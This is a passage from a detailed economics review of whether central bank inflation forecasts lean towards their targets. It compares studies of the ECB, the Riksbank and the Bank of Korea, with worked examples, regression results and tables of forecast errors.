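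An earlier version of the study, *The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections* (2021), reported that forecasts were too low when inflation was above target and too high when it was below. The later version emphasises only the under-prediction, although the estimates hardly differ. With data ending in 2019 and the threshold fixed in advance at 1.8%, the average errors at four quarters were 0.37 points above the threshold and −0.07 below it. The over-prediction was always small and was noticeable because it contrasted with the under-prediction. The 2021 version also found that staff revised their forecasts too little in response to news, but only when inflation was above target.

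The earlier version came out in April 2021, so the later surge in inflation cannot have caused its finding. Fixing the threshold beforehand also addresses the concern that the later version found a bias only by searching for the most favourable threshold.

### How too quick a return to target produces the bias

A forecaster who underestimates the persistence of inflation will make errors of this kind. Suppose that inflation is 2 points above target and 90% of the gap survives each quarter, but the forecaster assumes that only 70% does. The forecaster knows the target and current inflation exactly. After $h$ quarters the gap will average $2 \times 0.9^h$ and the forecaster will predict $2 \times 0.7^h$, so the average error is

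$$2\,(0.9^h - 0.7^h).$$

| Quarters ahead | Average gap | Forecast gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The error is small at one quarter because the mistake has had little time to compound. It peaks at five quarters, at 0.84 points, and then shrinks because inflation does return to target, but later than the forecaster expected. Misjudging the long-run mean instead causes a bias that keeps growing with the horizon.

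The bias is also easiest to detect at middle horizons. If the quarterly shocks have a variance of 1, the typical error from shocks alone is 1.00 points at one quarter, 1.57 at three and 2.20 at twelve. The bias is 40% of that error at one quarter, 49% at three and 24% at twelve. A bank with this fault could therefore fail a test at three quarters but pass one at twelve, even though its twelve-quarter forecasts are still half a point too low.

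If inflation started 2 points below target, every error would have the opposite sign, so the errors would cancel over a period with equal time above and below target.

The ECB's bias has the same direction as in this example and also peaks at middle horizons, but it is not symmetric. Three quarters ahead, the under-prediction above the threshold was four times the over-prediction below it. Granziera and colleagues also show that when inflation was high, the typical forecast was below 1.8% at horizons of three quarters or more. A forecaster who assumed too little persistence would predict a fast return to target, but not a fall below it, so part of the ECB's bias must have another source.

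A central bank can delay a change in policy if it forecasts that inflation will return to target sooner than it does. Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, recount that in December 2021, with inflation near 5%, ECB president Christine Lagarde noted that staff still projected it to settle below 2%. She considered a rate rise in 2022 very unlikely, but the ECB began raising rates that July, when inflation was close to 9%.

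### Assumptions, models or persuasion

Granziera and colleagues first tested whether errors in the assumptions behind the forecasts explained the effect of high inflation. The ECB takes its paths for oil prices and, since 2006, interest rates from financial markets, and assumes that the exchange rate will stay constant. They added the error in each assumption to the regression, one at a time. At four quarters, the difference between the two states was 0.46 points before these additions, and 0.48 after allowing for interest rates, 0.40 for exchange rates and 0.49 for oil prices. The estimate that allows for exchange rates is no longer significant, though it has barely changed in size. Oil price errors explained much of the inflation error one quarter ahead, but little of the difference between the states at longer horizons.

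They then asked whether ordinary forecasting models would have produced the same bias. They ran several on the data available at the time and tested the forecasts with the ECB's threshold. The table gives the average error when inflation was above that threshold.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Random walk | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Autoregression | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
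| Autoregression with the ECB's assumptions | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Always 1.8% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The random walk and both autoregressions over-predicted inflation when it was high, because they treated it as more persistent than it was. Granziera and colleagues therefore conclude that the models were not the source of the ECB's bias. But the vector autoregression, which forecasts output growth, inflation and interest rates together, had much the same bias as the ECB. Granziera and colleagues describe its errors as over-prediction, although the positive values mean that the forecasts were too low. The result for this model is also not robust, since the difference between the states reverses at the four-quarter horizon if the model has its own threshold.

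The autoregressions also use data from 1970 onward, so the lasting inflation of the 1970s may have made them too persistent for the euro area of the 2000s. If so, their bias is weak evidence about the ECB's own multi-equation models, which could still have had inflation returning to target too fast.

Always forecasting 1.8% gives the largest errors at the shortest horizon, so staff must have used what they knew about current inflation rather than just writing down the target. But they let the influence of current inflation fade too fast in their projections.

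Granziera and colleagues suggest that the ECB may have deliberately biased its forecasts. Households and firms that see a forecast of 2% may expect 2% and set wages and prices accordingly. In one theoretical model they cite, a central bank gains most from such persuasion at middle horizons, where it knows something the public does not and can still influence the outcome. In laboratory experiments, people playing central bankers announced forecasts that differed from their true ones. Capistrán's explanation, that a central bank treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, fits less well because it would bias the forecasts in the same direction whatever the current inflation rate.

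The idea that ECB staff shade their forecasts towards the inflation target to persuade others remains a conjecture. If staff simply underestimated how persistent inflation is, the bias would also peak at middle horizons, so the pattern across horizons cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Granziera and colleagues also have no direct evidence on judgement, which staff would have to use to shade the forecasts. A bias towards the target does not appear to be unique to the ECB, since economists have reported similar findings for the Bank of Korea.

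Private forecasters have less reason to steer expectations, so if they shared the bias, persuasion would be a poor explanation for it. *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation by the ECB's own staff, compares the ECB's projections with private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics. At four quarters, the private forecasts' root mean squared error was equal to the ECB's over the whole period and 2% smaller up to 2019, but that difference was not significant.

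However, equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal bias. Granziera and colleagues' estimates of the average errors four quarters ahead imply that bias adds about 0.08 to the mean squared error. Conrad and colleagues found a typical error of 0.91 percentage points at that horizon for 2001–21. Removing the bias would have lowered it to about 0.86, a 5% improvement that a comparison of accuracy could easily miss. A better test would apply the 1.8% threshold to the private forecasts.

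### Unbiased forecasts with little information

Conrad and colleagues examined the forecasts for 2001 to 2024 and asked how much they reveal about future inflation. They define the information content of a forecast as

$$IC_h = 1 - \frac{E(e_{t+h|t}^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_t)}.$$

A perfect forecast scores one. A forecast only as accurate as predicting average inflation scores zero, and a less accurate one has a negative score.

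| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–21: average error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2001–21: Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2001–21: information content | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2001–24: average error | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2001–24: Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 0.94 | −0.10 | −2.38 |
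| 2001–24: information content | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.17 |

The average errors are not significantly different from zero in either period, even where they reach half a percentage point. Conrad and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are unbiased and show hardly any inefficiency. That conclusion is lenient at the longest horizons, where the forecasts varied so little that the slopes are almost impossible to estimate precisely. At eight quarters, for example, the slope is −2.38 with a standard error of 2.05.

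To test whether a forecast is informative, they ask whether its slope exceeds one half. Suppose that the forecast consists of the best possible forecast, with variance $V$, plus unrelated noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error of the best forecast. Predicting the average instead adds $V$, because it discards everything the best forecast captured. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is

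$$\beta_h = \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2},$$

which equals one half exactly when the noise costs as much as the information is worth. The ECB's forecasts pass this test up to three quarters ahead. From four quarters on, Conrad and colleagues cannot reject the hypothesis that they are uninformative.

The sharp drop after three quarters is partly arithmetic, because inflation over four quarters combines four quarterly price changes. Three quarters ahead, one of these changes is for the current quarter, which staff largely know, while four quarters ahead they have to forecast all four. Before the surge, the mean squared error rose by 0.25 between the three-quarter and four-quarter horizons, but by less than 0.1 in total over the next four quarters.

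The benchmark also has an advantage, because Conrad and colleagues use average inflation over the same years as the forecasts. The negative scores at long horizons show that this average would have been a better forecast, but nobody at the ECB in 2005 could have known that inflation would average 2.1% up to 2024. A low score also does not necessarily mean poor forecasting, since a central bank that keeps inflation near its target leaves little variation in inflation for long-horizon forecasts to predict.

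These results are compatible with the bias that Granziera and colleagues report. Conrad and colleagues point out that a forecaster who assumes the wrong persistence can still be unbiased on average. The mistake changes the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, which in the worked example would be $(0.9/0.7)^h$, or 1.29 at one quarter, 2.13 at three and 2.73 at four.

The ECB's slopes rule out a mistake that large, but not a smaller one. Before the surge, they were 1.12 at three quarters (standard error 0.26) and 0.90 at four (standard error 0.59). If staff assumed that 85% of the gap survived each quarter when 90% did, the slopes would be 1.19 and 1.26, both within one standard error of the estimates. Forecasts a year ahead would then be 0.27 points too low when inflation was 2 points above target.

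That is still less than the 0.37 points that Granziera and colleagues found in normal times, when inflation was usually less than 2 points above target. The treatment of crises may explain some of the difference. Conrad and colleagues kept the 2008 forecasts, which were high and turned out to be far above actual inflation, and such errors lower the slope. Granziera and colleagues dropped the worst of these errors. The two studies' results fit together best if the ECB somewhat underestimated persistence and also tended somewhat to forecast too low when inflation was high.

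### The ECB's own evaluations

Chahad and colleagues used Rossi and Sekhposyan's rolling-window test to check whether the bias changed over time, rather than with the level of inflation, in forecasts from the end of 1998 to early 2024. The test rejected unbiasedness at every horizon of two quarters or more when the windows were 32 quarters long, but at none when they were 40 quarters long.

The failures came in windows ending in 2007–09 and around 2020, roughly the periods in which Kontogeorgos and Lambrias found opposite biases. But the result is fragile, since leaving out the forecasts made up to December 2000 removed the bias at horizons up to four quarters, even with the shorter windows.

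The evidence is clearer for inflation excluding energy and food, though the record at longer horizons is short. Staff consistently over-predicted this measure from 2013 to the first half of 2021, when inflation was low, and under-predicted it afterwards. The four-quarter errors changed sign only three times over the whole sample. Long runs are expected when successive errors reflect news from three of the same quarters, but eight years of over-prediction is hard to explain by this overlap alone. The pattern is also consistent with staff projecting too quick a return to target, because they kept expecting low inflation to recover.

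Chahad and colleagues also regressed the errors on the latest revisions and found that staff revised too little at horizons up to three quarters, with no clear sign of this further ahead. They point out that a rational forecaster hit by a series of shocks in the same direction could also appear to revise too little.

Chahad and colleagues then used the sensitivities in the ECB's models to recalculate the forecasts as if staff had known the true paths of the assumed variables. For 2012 to 2024, this reduced the typical error by 29% at four quarters and 40% at eight. Correcting oil prices alone reduced it by about 16% at both horizons. Page and Lambrias (2019), in *The performance of the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections since the financial crisis*, had already pointed to oil prices as a source of the inflation errors. After correcting all the assumptions together, Chahad and colleagues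 no longer found bias in the rolling test at one to six quarters ahead, but they still found it at seven and eight.

The staff may still be responsible for the bias, because the corrections cover foreign demand and foreign prices as well as oil and exchange rates, and ECB staff forecast the world economy themselves. If they misjudged it in a predictable way, their inflation forecasts were inefficient too. Correcting the exchange rate alone also removed the rejections at two to six quarters, although it changed the typical error by 1% at most. Exchange rates may have mattered more before the surge than this average suggests, but losing the rejections after such a small correction is another sign that the rolling test is fragile.

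Granziera and colleagues still found bias after allowing for one assumption at a time, while Chahad and colleagues found that correcting all the assumptions at once removed much of it. However, the two groups tested for different kinds of bias, and neither checked whether the effect of high current inflation survives the full correction. That test would help show whether staff misjudged how persistent inflation would be or the surrounding economic conditions.

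Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, report that errors in the ECB's short-term forecasts fell considerably after the end of 2022, to near their size before the pandemic. Much of the remaining error came from energy prices, which this time fell further than markets had expected. The return to normal accuracy in forecasts a few quarters ahead does not show whether staff still expect inflation to return to target too soon, because that mistake mainly affects forecasts about a year ahead.

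## The Riksbank: published forecasts compared with its models

If a central bank's forecasts return inflation to target too fast, the cause may be its models or its judgement, meaning the changes that staff and policymakers make to the models' forecasts. Economists cannot tell which from the published forecasts alone. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has stored the model forecasts that its staff gave the Executive Board before each decision, so economists can compare them with the forecasts the Board then published. The stored forecasts contain no hindsight, unlike those in the Bank of England's comparison, which came from a later version of its COMPASS model.

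The Riksbank aims for inflation of 2% and publishes forecasts up to three years ahead, including one for its own interest rate. For the current and next quarter, staff rely on statistical indicators and judgement. Beyond that they use two main models, MAJA and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR). MAJA, the successor to a model called Ramses, is a structural model of Sweden and its main trading partners. The BVAR is a statistical model that forecasts several variables together from their past behaviour and from prior beliefs, such as where inflation will settle in the long run.

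### What judgement has to achieve

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) gives the usual argument for judgement, that the forecaster has more information than the model. But the forecaster also has to use it well. As with forecast revisions, an adjustment to the model's forecast improves accuracy only if, on average, more than half of it shows up in the outturn. If staff raise a model forecast from 1% to 2%, inflation has to exceed 1.5% for the change to help.

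Staff can beat a model most easily when they have news about current prices, but such news soon becomes less useful. Suppose a tax rise lifts consumer prices by 0.4% this quarter. Annual inflation will be 0.4 percentage points higher this quarter and for the next three, after which the tax rise drops out of the comparison with a year earlier. Staff who know about the tax rise can forecast inflation in those four quarters better than a model that omits it. Further ahead, their knowledge helps only if the tax rise affects other prices too.

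Staff rarely have news of this kind about inflation two or three years ahead, so any adjustment at that horizon has to come from a view of how the economy works, or from a reluctance to move far from the target or the previous forecast.

### Over-predicted inflation after 2010

*Real-Time Forecasting for Monetary Policy Analysis* (Iversen, Laséen and colleagues, 2016) compared the Riksbank's published forecasts with those of its models, Ramses and the BVAR, in 40 forecasting rounds from February 2007 to December 2013. It used outturns up to the end of 2014 and horizons of three to twelve quarters. The table shows which forecasts had the lowest root mean squared error.

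| | Shorter horizons | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | BVAR, by a small margin | BVAR, by a large margin |
| GDP growth | Published, up to six quarters | Little difference |
| Exchange rate | Published | BVAR |
| Riksbank's interest rate | BVAR | BVAR |

Swedish inflation fell from 2011 and was below 1% for part of 2012 and 2013. The published forecasts were nearly always close to 2% at the two-year horizon, so they were too high on average, and the bias grew with the horizon. The BVAR was almost as accurate three years ahead as at the shortest horizons. At many horizons it was more accurate than a constant forecast equal to the period's average inflation rate, which was not known in advance. Most of its advantage over the published forecasts came from its smaller bias.

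Ramses had a similar bias without the Board's judgement, so a misspecified model could have produced much of the bias, even though it looks like the result of judgement holding the forecast near the target. In both models, inflation settles at about 2% in the long run, but Ramses returns to that level within the forecast period, while the BVAR approaches it very slowly. Staff also re-estimated the BVAR in every round, whereas for most of the period they ran Ramses with coefficients estimated on data that ended in mid-2008.

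The BVAR's success also comes largely from one episode of low inflation. For forecasts made in 2007–10, all the methods were about equally accurate up to eight quarters ahead. A model that predicts little change in inflation will be accurate when inflation stays low and inaccurate when it recovers quickly. At the three-year horizon, outturns were available only for forecasts made up to about the start of 2012. Iversen and colleagues did not run Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions or other formal tests of rationality, so their results show a large bias but not how likely it was to arise by chance.

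Judgement did better for output. No method predicted the depth of the 2008–09 recession, but the published forecasts came closer than either model. Iversen and colleagues conclude that judgement is useful in volatile times, when staff can react to events that models cannot take into account.

When staff fed their own forecasts for the first two quarters and for the world economy into the Ramses model, its inflation forecasts became more accurate up to two years ahead but less accurate after that.

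The way staff entered this information also affected the model's forecasts. From October 2010 to February 2013, they entered low foreign interest rates into Ramses as if everyone in the model had known about them in advance. This made the krona strengthen immediately in the model, which sharply lowered the inflation forecast. An evaluation in early 2013 found that forecasts made this way were less accurate, and staff changed the method. A model forecast can therefore depend on a good deal of judgement.

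### Whether the Board followed its models

Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, who evaluated Swedish monetary policy for parliament in 2016, blamed the over-prediction of inflation partly on too much faith in models. Lindé and Reslow (2017), in *It's a myth that the Riksbank's forecasts have been governed by models*, disagreed. They looked at forecasts made from 2006 to 2016 and explained each new published forecast $F^{new}$ by the two model forecasts and the previous published forecast for the same quarter:

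$$F^{new} = \omega_R F^{Ramses} + \omega_B F^{BVAR} + (1-\omega_R-\omega_B)F^{old} + \varepsilon.$$

The remainder, $\varepsilon$, measures new judgement. They left out the quarters covered by the nowcast, because the models took these from staff and would have seemed more influential than they were. Iversen and colleagues had already estimated the same kind of equation for 2007–13, with these weights:

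| | Previous published forecast | Ramses | BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Riksbank's interest rate | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| GDP growth | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Exchange rate | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The most accurate model for inflation got no weight. Iversen and colleagues suggest that the Board found Ramses more useful because its forecasts returned to target and staff could explain them by breaking them down into economic causes. Leaving out the previous forecast raised the weight on Ramses to 0.67. But this weight cannot show that the model had much influence, because the Board's forecasts would also have resembled those of Ramses if it had ignored the model and simply written down a path back to 2%.

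Lindé and Reslow concluded that judgement influenced the Riksbank's published forecasts far more than the models did. They also found that the published inflation forecasts were higher on average than those of both models. Since inflation turned out lower than forecast, judgement probably added to an upward bias that Ramses already had.

A large weight on the previous forecast can be reasonable, since the Riksbank published six forecasts in most of these years and two months seldom bring much news about inflation three years ahead. It is a problem if the Board responds to news too slowly. Suppose that the Board's first forecast for a given quarter, made three years ahead, is 2%, while a model correctly predicts 1% from the start. In each later round, the Board puts a weight of 0.86 on its last forecast and 0.14 on the model's. The published forecast is then too high by 1 percentage point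 at three years, 0.40 points at two years (after six rounds) and 0.16 points at one year (after twelve). Slow updating can thus make forecasts look good at short horizons and biased at long ones, even if the model is right throughout.

The Board also had a reason to publish forecasts near 2%. It sets the interest rate to return inflation to that target, usually within two to three years, and its forecast includes the effect it expects from that policy. Such a forecast is rational if the Board judges that effect correctly. After 2010, however, the interest rate was lower than the Board had forecast, which should have pushed inflation above its forecast. Inflation was still below the forecast, so the Board must have misjudged either the pressure on prices or the strength of its policy.

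A Riksbank study by Bonomolo, Den Reijer and colleagues (2017) reports that forecasters who do not set interest rates, in Sweden and abroad, also overestimated inflationary pressure in the decade after the financial crisis. Lindé and Reslow (2017), in *Do Swedish forecasters properly account for Sweden's international dependence?*, found that several Swedish forecasters, including the Riksbank, took too little account of developments in other countries. That would be a failure of strong efficiency, unrelated to any wish to show inflation on target.

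### The surge of 2022

In 2022 the errors went the other way and were much larger. *Riksbank Evaluation, 2015–2024* (Ravn and Wilkins 2026), which the Swedish parliament commissioned, reports that inflation averaged 7.7%, more than 6 percentage points above the forecast the Riksbank made in February 2021. The errors had been small in 2015–19. Through 2021 and into early 2022, the Riksbank kept forecasting that inflation would soon return to normal. In February 2022, when the latest inflation figure was 4.1% but only 1.7% excluding energy, the Board called inflationary pressures moderate. In April, with the latest figure above 6%, the Board raised interest rates.

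Some of this was bad luck. Durakovic, Johansson and Tysklind (2025), in *Lessons from the high inflation period*, point out that in January 2022 forward prices implied that almost every type of energy would get cheaper. But prices of intermediate goods, which firms use in production, had been rising unusually fast since early 2021, almost a year before consumer goods prices began to do so. Staff could see those costs building up. Swedish firms had absorbed part of such increases in their profit margins in the past, but this time they passed them on quickly.

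The models were poorly suited to that change. In MAJA, a fixed share of firms change their prices each quarter, however fast costs are rising, and inflation gradually returns to its long-run level after any shock. The effect of the exchange rate on prices is also constant, although Ravn and Wilkins cite estimates that 17.4% of a change in the krona reaches consumer prices when inflation is high and only 6.9% when it is low. The BVAR and the nowcasting models also did poorly. The nowcasting models rely on past relationships between indicators and inflation, and errors one to three months ahead widened sharply.

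Judgement should be most valuable when models fail like this, because people can recognise a situation that is missing from the data. But Ravn and Wilkins write that judgement "often worsened forecast accuracy" when structural shocks hit the economy. They give no figures for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2008–09 recession, when the published output forecasts were more accurate than the models'.

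They plausibly suggest that judgement might have failed because, after years of inflation below target, the Board seems to have worried more about inflation falling short again than about a large overshoot. But the same caution probably affected others, since most survey measures of expected inflation also stayed stable until early 2022.

### Published and model forecasts in 2023–25

The Riksbank's *Account of Monetary Policy 2025* (2026) compares recent forecasts with outturns for 2025. The forecasts are averages of those made in each year, and all figures are percentages.

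| Forecasts for 2025 | Made in 2023 | Made in 2024 | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: Riksbank | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Inflation: Ministry of Finance | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Inflation: National Institute of Economic Research | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Inflation excluding energy: Riksbank | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| GDP growth: Riksbank | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unemployment: Riksbank | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Riksbank's interest rate: Riksbank | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

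All three institutions under-predicted inflation by similar amounts. The Riksbank attributes its error mainly to a rapid rise in some food prices and to the yearly update of the price index weights, which usually lowers measured inflation but raised it in 2025. The Board correctly judged that these effects would pass, and it cut interest rates three times. By December inflation was back at 2.1%.

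The account also compares the published forecasts of 2023–25 with forecasts from MAJA and the BVAR, all starting from the same nowcast, at horizons of up to twelve quarters. Average errors for inflation were small up to a little over a year ahead, then grew because inflation was higher than forecast. The Riksbank describes these errors as negative, but they are positive when measured as outturn minus forecast. The published forecasts were slightly more biased than those of both models, by just under 0.2 points compared with the BVAR at the longer horizons, but their typical error was smaller than the models' up to six or seven quarters ahead.

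A forecast can be more biased than another and still be more accurate, because the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. Suppose a published forecast has an average error of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.8, while a model has an average error of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The root mean squared error is 0.94 for the published forecast and 1.04 for the model.

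Judgement also seems to have helped with GDP growth and unemployment. The published forecasts of GDP growth had smaller typical errors than the models' forecasts at all but the longest horizons, and the published unemployment forecasts were slightly better for the first two years. The Riksbank concludes that judgement improved the forecasts over most of the horizon, particularly at one to two years, and that the differences become small and uncertain towards the end. It adds that giving the models more weight could have reduced the bias.

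The evidence on bias at horizons of two years or more is limited because it all comes from 2025. The outturns end that year, so only forecasts made in 2023 have a known outturn two years later. Inflation in 2025 was also pushed up by a change to index weights that no model could have predicted. A pull towards the target doesn't explain why the published forecasts were lower than the models'. The Riksbank's forecasts for 2025 averaged 1.8%, so moving them closer to 2% would have raised them.

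The comparison also measures only part of what judgement does. To produce a "model forecast", staff take the previous published forecast $P_{v-1}$ and add the change in the model's own forecast $m$ since the last round:

$$M_v = P_{v-1} + (m_v - m_{v-1}).$$

The model forecast therefore inherits all the judgement of earlier rounds. If a model always predicts 1% and the Board always publishes 2%, the model's revision is zero, so its "forecast" in this comparison is 2%. The two then look equally biased, even though judgement caused all of the bias. The gap of nearly 0.2 points is what judgement added in an average round. If the Board lowered its forecast for the same quarter by that much several times, the total effect would be larger. Iversen and colleagues used the models' own forecasts, so their comparison better tests how much judgement contributes to long-horizon bias.

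Neither Swedish comparison provides much evidence about judgement in the nowcast, where it ought to help most. The Riksbank's account uses the same nowcast for every method, and Iversen and colleagues compare forecasts only from three quarters ahead.

### Judgement in British forecasts

Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, studied professional forecasters who assign probabilities to a range of outcomes for British inflation and output growth. They defined judgement as the difference between these probabilities and those from statistical models. They tested three kinds of judgement separately by changing the models' probabilities just enough to match the professionals' average forecast, their uncertainty or their view of which way the risks lay.

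Overall, the statistical models were difficult to improve on. Adopting the professionals' average forecast tended to improve accuracy at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. Adopting their views on how uncertain the outlook was made short-horizon forecasts worse, though it could improve estimates of extreme outcomes at longer horizons. Adopting their views on whether the risks were mainly upward or downward usually made forecasts worse.

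These professionals do not set interest rates and have no target to defend, yet their average forecasts also added most at short horizons. A lack of useful information about the distant future may therefore limit judgement as much as any attachment to the target. The result for uncertain times also supports what Iversen and colleagues found for Swedish output in 2008–09, and suggests that the failure of 2022 is less likely to be a general rule.

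Better records would allow a more direct test. As Coroneo notes, the Bernanke Review recommended keeping detailed records of judgemental changes to forecasts. If these records gave the size, horizon and reason for each change, researchers could check whether more than half of the change later showed up in the outturn, and whether changes based on news did better than those that moved the forecast back towards 2%.

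## The Bank of Korea and studies of many central banks

ECB staff tended to under-predict inflation when it was above target, and the Riksbank's two-year forecasts stayed near 2% while Swedish inflation fell below 1%. If central banks' forecasts generally lean towards their targets, the same pattern should appear in other countries. The Bank of Korea is a useful test because it announces its target and has changed it. The target was 3%, or a range centred on 3%, in every year from 1999 to 2015 except 2000, and it has been 2% since 2016.

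### The Bank of Korea's forecasts and its target

In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Eunkyu Seong and Seojeong Lee examined forecasts for 1999 to 2024, collected by hand from the Bank's press releases and its periodical *Economic Outlook*. The forecasts are for half-years, and the horizon runs from publication to the end of the half-year. A forecast for January to June has a horizon of one quarter if the Bank publishes it in February and zero if it publishes it in May.

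Earlier studies had generally found the inflation forecasts unbiased, and the standard tests mostly agree:

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 45 | 36 | 42 | 25 | 26 |
| Average error (standard error) | −0.08 (0.04) | −0.20 (0.12) | −0.23 (0.21) | −0.30 (0.47) | 0.13 (0.42) |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz slope (standard error) | 0.97 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.19) |
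| Mincer–Zarnowitz test (p-value) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

None of the Bank of Korea's average forecast errors is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and its forecasts fail the Mincer–Zarnowitz test only at four quarters. The slope of 0.42 at that horizon means the forecasts varied too much. Pulling forecasts towards a fixed target would make them vary too little, but the Korean target moved. If the year-ahead forecasts stayed near 3% up to 2015 and near 2% afterwards, high forecasts came before the low inflation of the mid-2010s and low forecasts before the surge of 2021–22. That would lower the slope even though the Bank was pulling its forecasts towards its target throughout.

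Seong and Lee then let the average error depend on whether inflation was above target when the Bank made the forecast:

$$e_{t|t-h} = \alpha_h\,d_{t-h} + \delta_h\,(1-d_{t-h}) + u_t.$$

Here $d$ equals one if inflation was at or below target and zero if it was above. Granziera and colleagues had to estimate the ECB's threshold, but Seong and Lee could use the announced target. A bias towards the target would make $\alpha_h$ negative and $\delta_h$ positive. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if its t-statistic is more than about 1.65 from zero in the expected direction.

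| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation at or below target: t-statistic | −1.42 | −3.12 | −1.79 | −2.03 | 0.05 |
| Inflation above target: t-statistic | −1.82 | 1.69 | 0.06 | 1.89 | 0.70 |
| Both averages zero (p-value) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Seong and Lee conclude that the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts one and three quarters ahead were biased toward the target, too high when inflation was below it and too low when inflation was above it. Using a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with separate coefficients for inflation below and above target, they reject rationality at every horizon except the current quarter.

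The pattern across horizons is odd, because the Bank has no obvious reason to lean towards its target at the one-quarter and three-quarter horizons but hardly at the two-quarter and four-quarter ones. Differences between the samples may explain this, since the Bank published irregularly before 2012 and the horizons therefore cover different years. At the three-quarter horizon, Seong and Lee have 15 forecasts made with inflation at or below target and ten made with it above, and the errors kept the same sign for years at a time. The standard errors also look too small. For the 13 one-quarter forecasts made with inflation above target, the estimated slope is 0.76 with a standard error of only 0.03.

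Seong and Lee's way of classifying the forecasts may also create some of the bias. They classify each forecast by actual inflation in the quarter it was published, a figure the Bank did not yet have. From 2013 to early 2019, the Bank published in the first month of each quarter, before any of that quarter's price data were out. If prices then rose unexpectedly, the surprise could both push inflation above target and make even a rational forecast too low.

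Suppose that 90% of the gap between inflation and target carries over to the next quarter, that the shocks have a variance of 1, and that the bank has no data for the current quarter. A rational forecast of average inflation over this quarter and the next would then appear, on average, 0.33 points too low when current-quarter inflation turned out above target and 0.33 points too high when it turned out below. The typical error would be 1.07 points, so this false bias is large enough to matter. At three quarters, the bias would be 0.27 points. Classifying forecasts by the last published inflation rate instead would remove it.

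If the Bank could have recognised a bias, it should also have been able to correct it. Seong and Lee tried four corrections based on errors from earlier periods. For two of these, the table shows the typical error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals. A ratio below one means the correction made the forecasts more accurate.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
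| Add a fraction of the last error, 2016–19 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Add the average past error in the same state, 2016–19 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Add a fraction of the last error, 2020–24 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Add the average past error in the same state, 2020–24 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

Before the pandemic, adding a fraction of the last error reduced the typical error one quarter ahead by 26%. Three quarters ahead, all four corrections made the forecasts worse in both periods. Seong and Lee had little data for estimating the corrections at that horizon, but the Bank could not have known much about its bias there either. The result supports Croushore's warning about errors that look predictable only in hindsight.

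The Bank's unemployment forecasts showed little bias, while its growth forecasts were too high on average at three and four quarters. Seong and Lee conclude that only the inflation forecasts are pulled towards the target. But they ran the state-dependent test only on inflation, because there is no agreed way to define the state for the other variables. The growth and unemployment forecasts might also have returned to normal too fast without failing the tests Seong and Lee ran on them.

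### Forecasts prepared for a committee

Seong and Lee suggest that policy considerations may influence a central bank's inflation forecasts because the bank is trying to control inflation. Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, looked for this influence in countries with inflation targets. They found that forecasts prepared for monetary policy councils may be biased towards the target, but found no clear evidence of this bias in other inflation forecasts. If slow learning or a run of bad luck were the cause, other forecasters should have shown the bias too. But a council's forecast can also be legitimately close to target, since it may include the effect of the council's own policy.

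Charemza and Ladley then modelled a committee that votes using a forecast that somebody may have altered. An earlier version of the paper, *MPC Voting, Forecasting and Inflation* (Charemza and Ladley, 2012), describes the procedure as a three-way vote similar to the Riksbank's. In the model, voting itself makes inflation more persistent and more volatile. If expected inflation is close to target, altering the forecast makes the committee less likely to hit the target and makes inflation more persistent still, even when the change is well meant.

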